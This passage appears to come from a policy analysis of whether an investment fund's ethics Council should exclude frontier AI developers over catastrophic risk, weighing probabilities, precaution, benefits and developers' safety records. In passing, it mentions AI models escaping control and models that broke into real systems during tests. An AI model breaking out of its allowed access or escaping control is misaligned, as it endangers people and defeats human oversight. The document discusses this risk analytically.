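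The Council's factors don't determine which comparison is right. In both, the disaster is extremely serious and the developer's link to it is equally close. Only the probability differs, and a word such as "low" could describe either figure. Without misreading the guidelines, one Council member might vote for exclusion with 1 percent in mind, and another might vote against it with 0.001 percent in mind. The period also matters, because a 1 percent annual risk adds up to almost 10 percent over a decade.

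Even if the guidelines set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the Council would have to decide whether the chance of this disaster was above or below 0.01 percent. Engineers can sometimes estimate such small probabilities for a nuclear power station, because they know how often its pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the ways an AI model might escape control.

Many people also don't think a one in 100,000 chance of ten million deaths is morally the same as 100 certain deaths. Some think the catastrophe is worse because no society could easily recover from it, while others think such a remote danger hardly counts. The Graver Committee wanted rules that people could accept for different reasons, and a rule based on expected deaths doesn't meet that standard.

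Precaution can't supply the missing risk estimate, but it affects who benefits from the uncertainty. The Council could give no weight to a developer's hope that safety research will keep up with its models, just as it gives none to a mining company's hope that a rainforest will grow back. A developer that skips outside tests and then says nobody has proved its models dangerous is in much the same position as Repsol was in Peru.

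Precaution helps most against developers that haven't looked for the danger, and much less against one that has tested its models extensively and still doesn't know. If any remaining uncertainty were enough, precaution would rule out almost every new technology, and the Council's decision to drop its PFAS investigation shows that the Council does not go that far. Precaution therefore mainly leads the Council to ask whether a company has done enough to find and limit the danger, which is easier to answer than how likely the disaster is.

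### The case for exclusion

The best case for exclusion relies on what developers say and do. They warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet they keep building more capable models. Anthropic has admitted that its standards would have been inadequate for future models, and four of the leading companies have weakened their promises to stop. If a chemical company described its next factory this way, investors would act before an accident happened. On this view, developers are already violating the norm by acting recklessly.

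The leading developers can reply that they are improving their precautions as they go. Anthropic said in April that it had found its errors and could see a way to keep the risk low. It also limits who can use the less safeguarded version of its newest model, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). To exclude the company today, the Council would have to predict that Anthropic's safeguards will fall behind its models. The fund has acted on such forecasts before, but a plan to train a better model does not make a catastrophe certain the way a plan to mine bauxite makes the loss of forest certain.

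This reply works only for companies that can show the improvements, so a developer with no real safety team can't ask the Council to trust its progress.

### The case against

A sceptic would first point out that nothing like the feared catastrophe has ever happened. The rule doesn't require past harm, but in every earlier forecast, the Council knew how the harm would come about. The Council can now point to models that broke into real systems during tests, but there is a large gap between those break-ins and millions of deaths. This objection is strong against a finding based on loss of control alone, but weaker against one based on misuse, because people already know how a virus or a cyberattack can kill.

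The disagreement among experts is another reason for restraint. If well-informed people put the risk anywhere from negligible to more than 10 percent, the Council's five members have no special ability to pick the right figure. But they can judge the developers' precautions without picking one, just as two engineers can disagree about how likely a dam is to fail and still agree that its owner should have inspected it.

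AI also has large benefits. Anthropic (2026) reports that people have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws before attackers could exploit them, and that the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. These are the company's own examples, but few people doubt that the technology is useful. Better medicines could easily outweigh an expected harm of 100 deaths, but they would have to save far more lives to outweigh 100,000.

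The Council has not usually weighed a company's benefits against its violations. For example, it recommended excluding Cognyte even though the company's software also catches criminals. Benefits should still affect which risks are worth taking, as they do in drug trials, but unlike trial patients, most people whom an AI disaster might kill have not agreed to the risk. It is also fairer to compare a company with a slower developer than with a world without AI, because many of the benefits would still come, a little later, if the company spent more time on testing.

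Finally, developers argue that rivals would continue if they stopped. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have expressed support for a possible pause, but only if other leading companies, including those in China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. This is a poor excuse for an investor who wants to avoid complicity. In the Graver Committee's example, a person who helps a bank robber get out is complicit even if the robber would have got out without help.

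A better version of the argument is that a careful developer makes the whole industry safer by staying at the front, because it sets standards and does research that others copy. If that is true, its participation reduces the risk and there is nothing to be complicit in. But every developer can say this about itself, and the weakened pledges suggest that competition has also made the careful companies less careful. The Council could reasonably give the argument some weight for a company that publishes its safety research and supports binding rules, and none for a company that does neither.

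### All developers or only the least careful?

If the Council decided that building frontier AI is unacceptable until someone can show that it is safe, all the leading developers would fail, since none of them got better than a D+ for existential safety. The threshold is absolute, so the fund could exclude even the best company in an industry. It could exclude every shoe manufacturer, for example, if they all used forced labour.

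But the Mestad Committee warned against excluding whole industries, which suggests a narrower finding against developers that ignore precautions their competitors have shown to be possible. On the published evidence, the clearest candidate in the fund's portfolio is xAI, which the fund holds through its shares in SpaceX. xAI could have a safety team, as its rivals do. The Council would still have to give the company a chance to respond, since the index covers what xAI has made public and may have missed unpublished work.

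The least careful developer may not be the most dangerous, though. Mistral came last in the index, but a weak model with poor safeguards may endanger fewer people than a very strong one with good safeguards. Anthropic got the best grade while building some of the most capable models in the world. The Council would therefore have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the models it builds. That standard would become stricter as the models improved, so a developer that passes this year could fail next year even if it were just as careful.

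The evidence on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is not strong enough to support a confident finding that the risk they pose is unacceptable, or to rule that out. They test their models and publish much of what they find, but outside reviewers have not been able to confirm that this is enough. The old guidelines allowed companies to be placed under observation when there was this kind of doubt. A later finding against one of the three would be much easier to defend if the company released a model after its own tests showed that the safeguards were inadequate, or if it stopped letting outsiders check.
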